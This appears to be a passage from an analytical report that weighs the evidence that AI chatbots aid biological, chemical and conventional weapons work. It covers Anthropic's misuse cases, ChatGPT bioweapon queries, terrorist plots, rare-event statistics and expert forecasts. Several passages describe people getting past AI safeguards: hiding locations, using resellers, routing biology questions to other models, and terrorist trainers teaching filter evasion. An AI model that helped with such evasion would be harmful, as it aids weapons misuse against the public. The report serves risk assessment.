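Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of possible weapons-related research done using Claude. The report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

| Subject of the research | Model | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
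|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Not stated | Edited research documents, after the block on an earlier grant application | Blocked the grant application |
| Bird flu | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text over several weeks | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest class of models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
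| Animal venoms | Not stated | Helped compile a catalogue of toxins and design variants | Mostly did not block it |
| Several other toxins | Not stated | Helped with redesign work and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

Anthropic estimated the uplift in only one of these cases. It judged that the bird flu researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It called this uplift limited and substantially lower than a more capable model would have given. The estimate seems plausible, because both models were well behind Anthropic's best by then. But Anthropic was judging its own product by reading the conversations, and it had no comparison with what the researcher would have done without Claude.

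The orthopoxvirus case may be better evidence about current models. Opus 5 was far more capable than the models in the bird flu case, and it supplied the grant application's central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. An hour's use of a chatbot may have replaced weeks of a scientist's writing. But Anthropic gave no estimate of uplift for this case, and a grant application only proposes future research. The proposal also focused on weakening the virus, though Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to strengthen it.

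The ladder fits these cases badly because it assumes a person who wants to cause harm, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists did. It describes them as working scientists, and withheld the names of their institutions and countries partly because identifying them could put them in danger. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, by Volz, quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Without evidence of intent, even a physical step shows only that a laboratory was doing research. File labels suggested that the bird flu researcher's group probably had the virus in its laboratory, but the group would have had it with or without Claude.

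Anthropic had reasons to be suspicious. The users came from countries where it doesn't offer its service, and they hid their locations or went through unauthorised resellers. The chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in reports to a national programme. These signs also have innocent explanations. A scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude at all, military institutes also work on vaccines, and researchers often keep unpublished work vague. Several such signs together justify an investigation, but after carrying one out, Anthropic still didn't know whether the work was innocent.

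It argues that this uncertainty is to be expected, because open malice is a sign of an unsophisticated user and a capable one would make the work look legitimate. Even the scientists doing the work may not know its purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The history is a fair warning, but if suspicious and innocent-looking conversations are both grounds for concern, the conversations cannot establish intent, and evidence of it has to come from elsewhere. For Biopreparat, some of that evidence came from Ken Alibek, the programme's first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992.

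The five cases also don't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose its most notable examples. In one broader check, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic did not say how many.

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use work and routinely get around its access controls to use Claude for it, often knowing that the work is dual-use. It does not take them as evidence that biological threats with uplift from Claude are imminent. It also concludes that its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, work well in the areas they were designed for, but that a growing range of dual-use work falls outside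 those areas.

The first conclusion is well supported if the facts are as Anthropic states them, but the claim about the classifiers needs a qualification. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the platform's operator was back within days. The operator had the platform send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and tested that they did not reach Claude. Anthropic later saw documents suggesting that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. The filter had worked, but the research continued, and part of the record was now with companies that may not have been looking for it.

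Two outside experts who reviewed the findings before publication drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world support for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Both experts assume an intent that Anthropic said it could not establish and that the published cases don't show. They may still be right, perhaps because of what they know about particular state programmes.

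Others doubted that the public should believe any of it. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it uncritically. One social media post isn't much of an authority, but the complaint about verification is correct for outsiders, who can't look up the grants or ask the laboratories without the names of institutions or countries. Weber and Monarez reviewed what Anthropic had written but did not check the conversations behind it.

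There are still reasons to give the account some credence. It includes several facts that are embarrassing for Anthropic, such as the operator's quick return and three projects that its filters mostly or entirely let through. A company inventing a success story would probably have left these out. Anthropic also shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and other AI companies, who can check some of them. A panel of independent scientists, bound to confidentiality and given the full conversations, could answer most of the complaint without exposing anyone.

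The same publication describes a conventional weapons case in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, carried out a test launch, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had failed. These conversations record a physical event and connect it to Claude's help, but they do not show that the help was decisive. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. None of the five biological cases includes comparable evidence, such as a user reporting the outcome of an experiment that Claude had designed.

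### Questions put to ChatGPT

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal described a much larger and more varied group of users than state-linked scientists. Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies, as well as policy advisers and weapons researchers. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. This matters because the headlines grouped poisons with biological weapons, and a poison threatens far fewer people than a contagious disease does.

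The account reaches the second rung of the ladder, which requires a harmful answer that a specialist has checked. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that biology and terrorism experts who read the conversations found some answers lethally accurate and simple enough for someone with only high-school biology to follow. However, the account doesn't give a rate, so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT usually helped or refused. Experts reading a text can also overlook where a beginner would get stuck.

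It is unclear how many of these people wanted to hurt anyone. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, people familiar with the exchanges did not know whether the requests, which also went to rival chatbots, were real efforts to make weapons or attempts to test what the chatbots would say. Pearl's impression was that the Journal was describing real use by the public, not safety exercises. Both accounts could be true, since a member of the public may be a novelist, a student, a journalist or someone who enjoys provoking chatbots into giving bad answers. The most alarming conversation came from a user who asked how to make a toxin and also mentioned killing their parents. Even this could have been a provocation, but someone should have found out whether it was.

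OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities. The company says it reports conversations to the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. This suggests it saw no such risk in these cases, though its reasons are not public. The public has no information about what any of these users did next, so it would be a mistake to count them as either hundreds of near misses or hundreds of people who did nothing.

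OpenAI also responded that its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", that it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions, and that it tests every model before release. This may well be true of its newer models, but it doesn't change what happened in the earlier conversations. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports, citing the Journal, that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it might help people with little education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers.

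Whether ChatGPT's answers added any risk depends on what the users could have found elsewhere. The Decoder treats it as an open question whether chatbots create new dangers or only make existing information easier to find. Pearl's article suggests that, for now, reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models. The Journal's investigation does not show which view is right, because nobody compared the answers with what was available elsewhere. The many articles about the investigation are all based on the Journal's reporting, so they count as one source.

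### Terrorist plots with conventional weapons

When intent is clear, the known uses of AI are mostly conventional. In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in which chatbots had played a supporting role. The study focused on attack preparation rather than propaganda, and on Europe and North America, where the researchers had identified at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025.

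The ICCT's opening example shows how little public evidence there can be. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager had used AI in the potential planning. The details remain secret, so an outsider can place the case no higher than the first rung, and only on the word of the police.

The ICCT selected plots that involved AI, so its collection can show what plotters use chatbots for, but not whether they get further than plotters who don't. Finding that out would require a comparison with similar plots in which nobody used AI. The total of twelve alone is also not evidence about biological or chemical weapons, because plots with guns or bombs count equally towards it.

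A larger count has the same limitations. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of the internet, identified 30 cases of AI assistance to terrorist plots, with a combined death toll of more than 70, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). One was the November 2025 car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi, which killed at least a dozen people. An engineer linked to the plot had reportedly used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. The death toll includes everyone killed in attacks with some connection to AI, whether or not AI contributed to their deaths. In the Delhi case, it isn't clear whether ChatGPT contributed anything that the YouTube videos did not.

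Most of these counts come from police statements and news reports. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, instead conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both of the group's factions had set up AI units, and that ISIS trainers had taught commanders how to get round chatbots' safety filters. Former members described using AI to plan attacks, improve explosive devices, maintain weapons and avoid detection.

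Interviews can reveal things that no AI company could see, such as how an organisation trains its people and what they do with an AI's answers. One faction used AI to copy motorcycle stunts from a film so that fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. If this account is accurate, the group acted on the AI's help, but the help did it more harm than good. A terrorist group's enthusiasm for AI is poor evidence that AI makes it more effective.

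The interviews have weaknesses too. The interviewees were recalling events without chat logs to check against, and former members of a terrorist group may have reasons to exaggerate or to play things down. Juelich did most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, and some in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). The interviewees were therefore describing models much less capable than those of late 2026.

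Some of the former members said the group had previously considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. Juelich nevertheless found that its use of AI "remains conventional", and presented this as a reason to take the risk of chemical and biological misuse seriously. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, she has also argued that the public focus on chemical and biological scenarios overlooks how extremists actually use AI. The two positions are consistent because the first is about what such groups might do later and the second is about what they do now.

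Her findings on biological and chemical weapons are mixed. Boko Haram had violent intent, access to all the main chatbots and training in how to evade their safeguards, so neither safeguards nor a lack of willingness kept it from using AI for weapons work. It used the help to build better bombs. The interviews do not settle whether bombs served its purposes well enough or biological and chemical weapons were still too difficult. The 27 people interviewed might also not have known about a secret project.

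### A well-documented bombing

A case in Las Vegas produced good public evidence of chatbot use. On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel, injuring seven people. Less than a week later, Las Vegas police held a news conference and displayed questions he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and related purchases. They also had his written notes and video footage of his journey. OpenAI said ChatGPT had answered with publicly available information and had warned him against illegal activity.

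In this case, the public could learn within days who had asked the chatbot questions, what he had asked and what he had then done, and the police and the company agreed that he had used it. The evidence for the first four rungs is good, except that it lacks the full text of the chatbot's answers. The fifth rung is still uncertain, because even this very well-documented case did not establish that AI help was decisive. At the time of the news conference, investigators had not determined exactly what set off the explosion, and Livelsberger, who had served in the special forces, might have managed without ChatGPT.

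A biological case would probably be much harder to document. An explosion has an obvious time and place, so police can start looking for the person responsible within minutes. People infected with a pathogen fall ill days later, in different places, and doctors may at first think the outbreak is natural. Anthropic makes this point about chikungunya, which already circulates in nature. By the time anyone suspected an attack, the perpetrator could have deleted conversations or destroyed a computer.

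The questions asked in a biological case would be less revealing than Livelsberger's, because many thousands of people work with viruses for a living. A biological project would also probably take months and involve repeated failures, with help from colleagues, textbooks and perhaps several AI systems. Investigators would have to work out which advice led to the attempt that succeeded. Chemical cases are probably in between, because poisoning can be quick and a laboratory can often identify the substance, but the Gates case shows that physical evidence can easily be missing.

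The public record of AI use is far richer for computer crime than for biological or chemical harm. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported cyberattacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It grades each by the strength of the evidence. For 146 of them, the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator had stated that AI was involved and had evidence, such as the provider's logs or recovered prompts. In another 110, a credible security firm or agency had inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. In the remaining 33, AI use was only suspected. Independent confirmation is scarce even for computer crime, since two or more independent publishers had reported on only 57 of the incidents.

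The same grading would probably put all five of Anthropic's biological cases in the top category, because Anthropic runs the model and says the scientists used it. But nobody has shown that any of the scientists meant harm.

The difference between the two fields comes partly from what the AI system produces. In a cyberattack, its output is often code that forms part of the weapon, which investigators can recover and read. A chatbot's advice about biology leaves no such trace in a microbe or a toxin. Biological design tools might be an exception, since investigators could compare a released agent's genetic sequence with a tool's designs, if someone had kept them.

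## What can be inferred when there are so few incidents?

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no public case has shown a biological or chemical attack that depended on an AI system's help. A short calculation shows that four years without such a case is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

### Four quiet years

Suppose such attacks happen independently of one another, at a steady average rate of λ a year. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting rare events, gives the chance of seeing none in T years:

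P(no attacks) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the silence, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

If four years pass without an attack, the upper bound on the attack rate at 95% confidence is 0.75 a year, or three attacks every four years. Even if the true rate were that high, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no attacks in four years. Lowering the bound to 0.02 a year, or one attack every 50 years, would take 150 years without an attack.

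When a side effect does not appear in a drug trial, medical researchers use the same reasoning, which they call the rule of three. If none of n patients has the side effect, the upper bound on its frequency is 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero cases do not show that a drug is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the bound can also make a side effect seem more common than it is. Likewise, 0.75 attacks a year is an upper limit, not an estimate, since four years without an attack are also what one would expect if the true rate were zero.

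It is often more useful to compare two specific views. Suppose that, without AI, serious attacks of some kind would happen at a rate of 0.02 a year, and that the question is whether AI has doubled this to 0.04. The chance of four years without an attack is e^(−0.08), or 92%, at the lower rate and e^(−0.16), or 85%, at the higher one. The ratio between them, called the likelihood ratio, shows how far the evidence should shift someone's opinion:

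e^(−0.16) / e^(−0.08) = e^(−0.08) ≈ 0.92

Someone who first thought the two views were equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of 48% instead of 50%. It would take 150 years without an incident for the ratio to reach one in twenty.

A single attack would not settle the question either. One attack in four years is about 1.85 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 65%. Investigators' findings about how the attacker had used AI would be much more informative than the count.

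Even these figures overstate how much can be inferred from the absence of attacks. They assume a steady rate, but the models of 2022 were far weaker than those of 2026. If only the models released since the middle of 2025 are good enough to matter, the relevant period without attacks is about a year and a half, and the upper bound rises to two attacks a year. Weapons projects also take time, so someone who started one with a 2025 model might still be working on it.

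### When silence is informative

The absence of known attacks is strong evidence against predictions of frequent attacks, provided that people would have noticed them. The table gives the chance of four years with no known attacks at different attack rates, first if every attack is discovered and then if only a quarter are.

| True attacks per year | Chance of four quiet years if all come to light | Chance if a quarter come to light |
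|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92% | 98% |
| 0.04 | 85% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 47% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 14% |

Four years without a known attack are very strong evidence against a prediction of two highly visible attacks a year, but they are consistent with a prediction of one every five years. The 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.75 attacks a year if every attack comes to light, but 3 a year if only a quarter do. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had none, burglary there must be rare, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

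Large attacks are easier to detect than small ones. Nobody would overlook an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, although they might think it was natural. A single poisoning can be mistaken for an illness, and even when police recognise an attack, they may never learn that the attacker used a chatbot. The small number of known incidents is therefore better evidence that large attacks are rare than that small ones are. It is also better evidence about how often attacks happen than about how often attackers use AI.

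The absence of attacks can be evidence against a claim that predicted one. In January 2010, a US commission on weapons of mass destruction repeated its warning that a bioterrorist attack that would change the character of life in the world's democracies was highly likely within about four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010). No such attack followed. If "highly likely" means 80%, the commission had given the absence of an attack a probability of 20%, while a sceptic who thought an attack very unlikely would have given it nearly 100%. The absence of an attack was therefore about five times as probable on the sceptic's view as on the commission's. The commission could answer that precautions had prevented an attack, but it would need evidence of that.

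Counting smaller, more common events can also reveal more from a few years of data. If a type of incident used to happen once a year and AI had doubled the rate, we would expect eight in four years instead of four. Observing four would favour "no change" over a doubling by more than three to one.

But this works only if the rate would otherwise have stayed the same, and rates often change for other reasons. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found that chemical incidents in a global terrorism database fell from 32 in 2016 to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. They could not establish why. The fall happened before ChatGPT existed, but if a similar rise or fall had happened after 2022, many people would have attributed it to AI.

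### The historical record

The rate of past attacks depends heavily on what counts as an attack. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analyses a database of 565 events between 1990 and 2020 that involved people or groups acting independently of any state. Of these, 434 involved chemical agents and 123 biological ones, or about 14 and four a year. The chemical events killed 965 people and the biological ones 19.

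This database includes plots and threats as well as attacks, but leaves out purely criminal cases. It relies on public sources, so it probably misses events in countries with little press freedom. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a narrower count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, plus 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015. Many of the incidents were hoaxes or harmed nobody. Only one of the 42, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone, and the crimes killed one person in total. The death counts in the two sources also differ, since the anthrax letters killed five people and Tin and colleagues count 19 deaths.

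By the narrower count, deadly bioterrorism happened once in 43 years, a rate of about 0.02 a year. The doubling example uses the same rate, so it roughly describes the real situation. If AI had doubled the historical rate, four years of data would almost certainly not reveal it.

Averages are also a poor guide to the worst cases. In March 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. If the database that Tin and colleagues used has a similar figure, this one attack accounts for more than 70% of all injuries from chemical events in 31 years, and without it the average falls from 17 injuries per event to about five. At the beginning of 1995, the averages would have given little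 reason to expect an attack on that scale.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed with biology

Aum Shinrikyo had the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known non-state group, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. By 1995, the group had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993, the group repeatedly released material intended to kill, but apparently harmed no one. It pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones and eventually instead of them.

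Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks the group most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either of the two bacteria it seriously tried to use. But he describes the failure as overdetermined, because even with a harmful strain, the group would probably have struggled to grow it, would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and would have made few other people ill. Several steps in the chain had a probability of success close to zero, so help with any one of them would not have been enough.

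One interpretation of the case is that biological weapons are hard to make and use, whatever information people have. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that if a group with such resources and motivation failed, mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people had claimed. Bleek particularly emphasises tacit knowledge, because the programme's head knew about viruses but had no practical experience with bacteria. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, compares the problem to cooking, where having a recipe does not mean you can bake a soufflé.

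The group was also badly organised for the task. It had a short attention span, followed its leader's whims, and spent some of its time on ideas such as earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. In one case, it released its material even though its own tests had shown that the material had no effect.

The other reading is that AI could lower these obstacles. A chatbot that can troubleshoot experiments might substitute for the experienced colleague that the programme's head lacked. Righetti identifies three technical barriers for a lone attacker who wants to start an epidemic: finding a suitable virus, laboratory skill and operational planning. He treats the last two as things a future AI system might teach. Aum's persistence also supports this reading. The group kept trying for years despite repeated failures, and Bleek warns that failed attacks may come before more successful ones.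 Better advice would help such a group more than one that gives up after its first failure.

Aum ignored the results of its own tests, so it might well have ignored a chatbot too. But a chatbot might help a small, disciplined group that lacks only practical skill, and Aum's history doesn't show how such a group would do with AI. Laboratory trials can test whether people with a chatbot get past the steps that need practical skill, but not whether a violent organisation would listen to advice.

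The readings may also apply differently to chemistry. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig as saying that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained person making chemical weapons can follow a recipe. The man who led Aum's work on sarin had a master's degree in organic chemistry. If a chemist can work mostly from written instructions, a chatbot might help an untrained person more with chemistry than with biology. But it would help trained chemists less, because they could already manage without one.

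Aum's first biological attacks also show that the police can miss such attacks. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the group's buildings and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack in 1995. An official count of biological attacks in Japan at the start of 1995 would have missed all of Aum's, although the group had carried out several in and around Tokyo.

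### Substitutes for incidents

Since attacks are so rare, researchers also study more frequent events. Near misses are the closest substitute, and the neighbours' complaint shows that they can contain a warning. But the number of known near misses depends on how hard the police look. If police start searching every suspect's chat history, the number of plots recorded as "involving AI" will rise even if the plotters' behaviour has not changed.

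Similarly, AI companies' reports of misuse can't show how common misuse is. They can reveal unexpected kinds of use, as Anthropic's five cases show, and a company can notice suspicious questions long before anyone takes a physical step. But the number of cases rises when a company improves its filter or counts more kinds of questions as misuse, and falls when users switch to open-weight models. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using the rate of such reports to classify how frequent a side effect is. The same caution should apply to a company's count of banned accounts.

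Chain models estimate each step separately, so they do not need incidents, but their results depend on assumptions that researchers would normally test against incidents. Sandberg and Nelson assume that the steps are independent, that an actor's chance of completing each one rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power, and that power is distributed very unequally, with many weak actors and a few strong ones. From these assumptions they can work out who would most likely be responsible if an attack occurred. This helps in deciding which actors to watch, but it does not show how likely an attack is or whether real actors fit the curve.

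Righetti estimates how likely an attack is, using case studies, interviews and comparisons with other fields. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed his model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the yearly probability that a lone attacker or very small group would start an epidemic was 0.1% without the AI capabilities in his scenario and 0.6% with them. His own estimates were 0.15% and 1.0%. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, because the reviewers had read his reasoning first, and people who start from the same figures tend to end up near them.

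### Expert forecasts

The largest survey of experts on this subject is Williams, Righetti and colleagues' *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants answered first without conditions, then again for 13 scenarios about what AI might be able to do. They also estimated how much certain safeguards would help. They gave their answers between December 2024 and February 2025, according to WISH Pittsburgh.

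| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against users who try to bypass AI safeguards, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that the superforecasters' answers for the AI scenarios were similar. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched them by April 2025.

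Taken at face value, these results mean that the risk is now 1.5% a year, five times the baseline. One reason to doubt this is that the experts' median estimates do not fit together well. An AI system that enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus would be far more alarming than one that did well on a test, yet their median estimate of the risk was slightly lower for the first system. With 46 experts and such small probabilities, the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that the exact numbers are unreliable.

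Second, a later FRI survey, reported in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, did not find the increase. The 77 participants were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They considered a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. AI had already passed the virology test by then, but the median probability was still 0.3%. The panels were different, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind. A test result may seem less important once it has happened and no disaster has followed.

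The later survey also made it possible, unusually, to check such forecasters against a known result. Before Active Site published its laboratory trial with novices, the forecasters predicted what percentage of participants would complete its three main tasks. The median forecast was 12% for people with only the internet and 27% for people who also had chatbots. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

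The first survey's panel underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test, while the second's overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. These errors are compatible because a high test score does not establish uplift.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It makes sense that the change was small, because the trial tested novices with models from the middle of 2025 and had no bearing on experts, accidents or the number of people who want to cause an outbreak. The forecasters also thought that much larger uplift would raise the risk only moderately. If a future trial found that 25% of people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate would be 0.7%.

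Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so they may have moved closer together partly to conform. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave lower estimates of the risk, with a median of 0.18% before they knew the results and 0.10% afterwards. This is weak evidence that the risk is lower, because predicting laboratory results is a different skill from predicting terrorism.

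Experience will not show which estimate is right any time soon. By the same arithmetic as before, it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by twenty to one. The estimates are also not independent, since Righetti co-wrote FRI's 2025 study and FRI helped run the survey for his model. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between independent estimates.

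Earlier surveys give little reason for confidence in expert forecasts. Righetti mentions one from 2005 in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That was much too low if every minor incident counted, since the historical record has about 14 chemical events a year, and probably much too high if only catastrophes counted. FRI's questions are better because they specify a number of deaths and a year. Their forecasts are a useful summary of what informed people believe, but they can't substitute for evidence about what those people don't know.

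### Evidence that stays secret

Some relevant evidence may exist but not be public. Intelligence agencies may know of plots that never reached the news, and AI companies have conversations and test results that they publish only in part.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that information, rather than materials, is increasingly the main security concern in biology, and recommend considering how much a new finding would help both good and bad actors. A full account of how a chatbot helped one plotter could show another what to ask. Agencies also have informants to protect, prosecutors have trials to prepare, and companies owe their users some privacy. But a company can also use secrecy to hide a failed safeguard or an exaggerated claim, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

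Secret evidence is not necessarily better than public evidence. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* found that many US assessments, by intelligence agencies and others, concentrated on narrow technical details and neglected the social and scientific factors that affect terrorist threats. Intelligence analysts had only limited, ad hoc contact with science advisers, so they may hold evidence that they cannot judge and that qualified scientists never see. Sometimes nobody has collected the evidence. Apparently nobody had questioned key members of Aum in detail about the biological programme before Danzig's team interviewed them, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people.

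When an official announces that secret evidence shows AI helped a plotter, the public should ask how likely the same announcement would be if AI had made no difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the agency would make it in 90% of cases where the help mattered and in 45% of cases where it did not. The announcement is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so someone who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 67% likely. The announcement deserves some weight, but much less than a public case that others can examine.

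Review by outside experts with a security clearance or a confidentiality agreement could make such a claim more credible. The experts would need to see the original records, not only a written account. They should also choose which cases to examine, or draw them at random, because a company that selects the cases largely determines the result. If they had to answer questions fixed in advance, such as whether the chatbot's advice was correct and whether the person could have found it elsewhere, they could publish their answers and any disagreements without revealing the advice. The independent review of the genetic evidence in the anthrax case shows why this is worth doing.

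Where outside review is impossible, agencies and companies could at least publish better summaries. They could state how many cases they examined, how they chose them, how far each one got, what kind of model the person used and how confident the analysts are. None of this would help an attacker. Summaries would be most useful if published every year, including years with nothing to report. A report of zero cases from an agency that looked carefully is evidence that attacks are rare, but readers can't infer this from the absence of a report if the agency publishes only when it has something alarming to announce.

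## What do demonstrations and test scores establish?

With so few incidents to study, people who warn that AI could help with weapons usually point to AI models' test scores or to demonstrations in which someone gets an AI system to produce something dangerous. Both are evidence for the first of the five claims, that a system can produce dangerous information, but people often use them to support the third, that the information would improve what an attacker can do.

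### Toxic molecules and a classroom exercise

The best-known demonstration in chemistry comes from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022). Urbina and Ekins worked for a small American company that designed drugs with a machine-learning model, which normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological arms control, they set the model to generate toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 candidates. One was VX, among the deadliest known nerve agents, which was not in the model's training data.

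The list included VX, so at least part of it was dangerous. Nobody made any of the new molecules on it, so nobody knows how many would have been stable, as toxic as predicted, or possible to make. The demonstration showed that a tool for designing medicines could also propose poisons, with little extra work by the specialists who ran it. It did not test whether anyone else could have done the same, or what an attacker would gain. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which chemists had known about for decades, so a terrorist group does not need a new molecule. New molecules might matter more to a state that wanted an agent missing from lists of banned substances.

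The 2023 exercise that Peppin and colleagues faulted for lacking a comparison group took place in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Within an hour, chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and told the students how someone might obtain them. The exercise showed that the chatbots of the time would discuss such a plan with beginners, but nobody tested whether the beginners could have acted on the advice.

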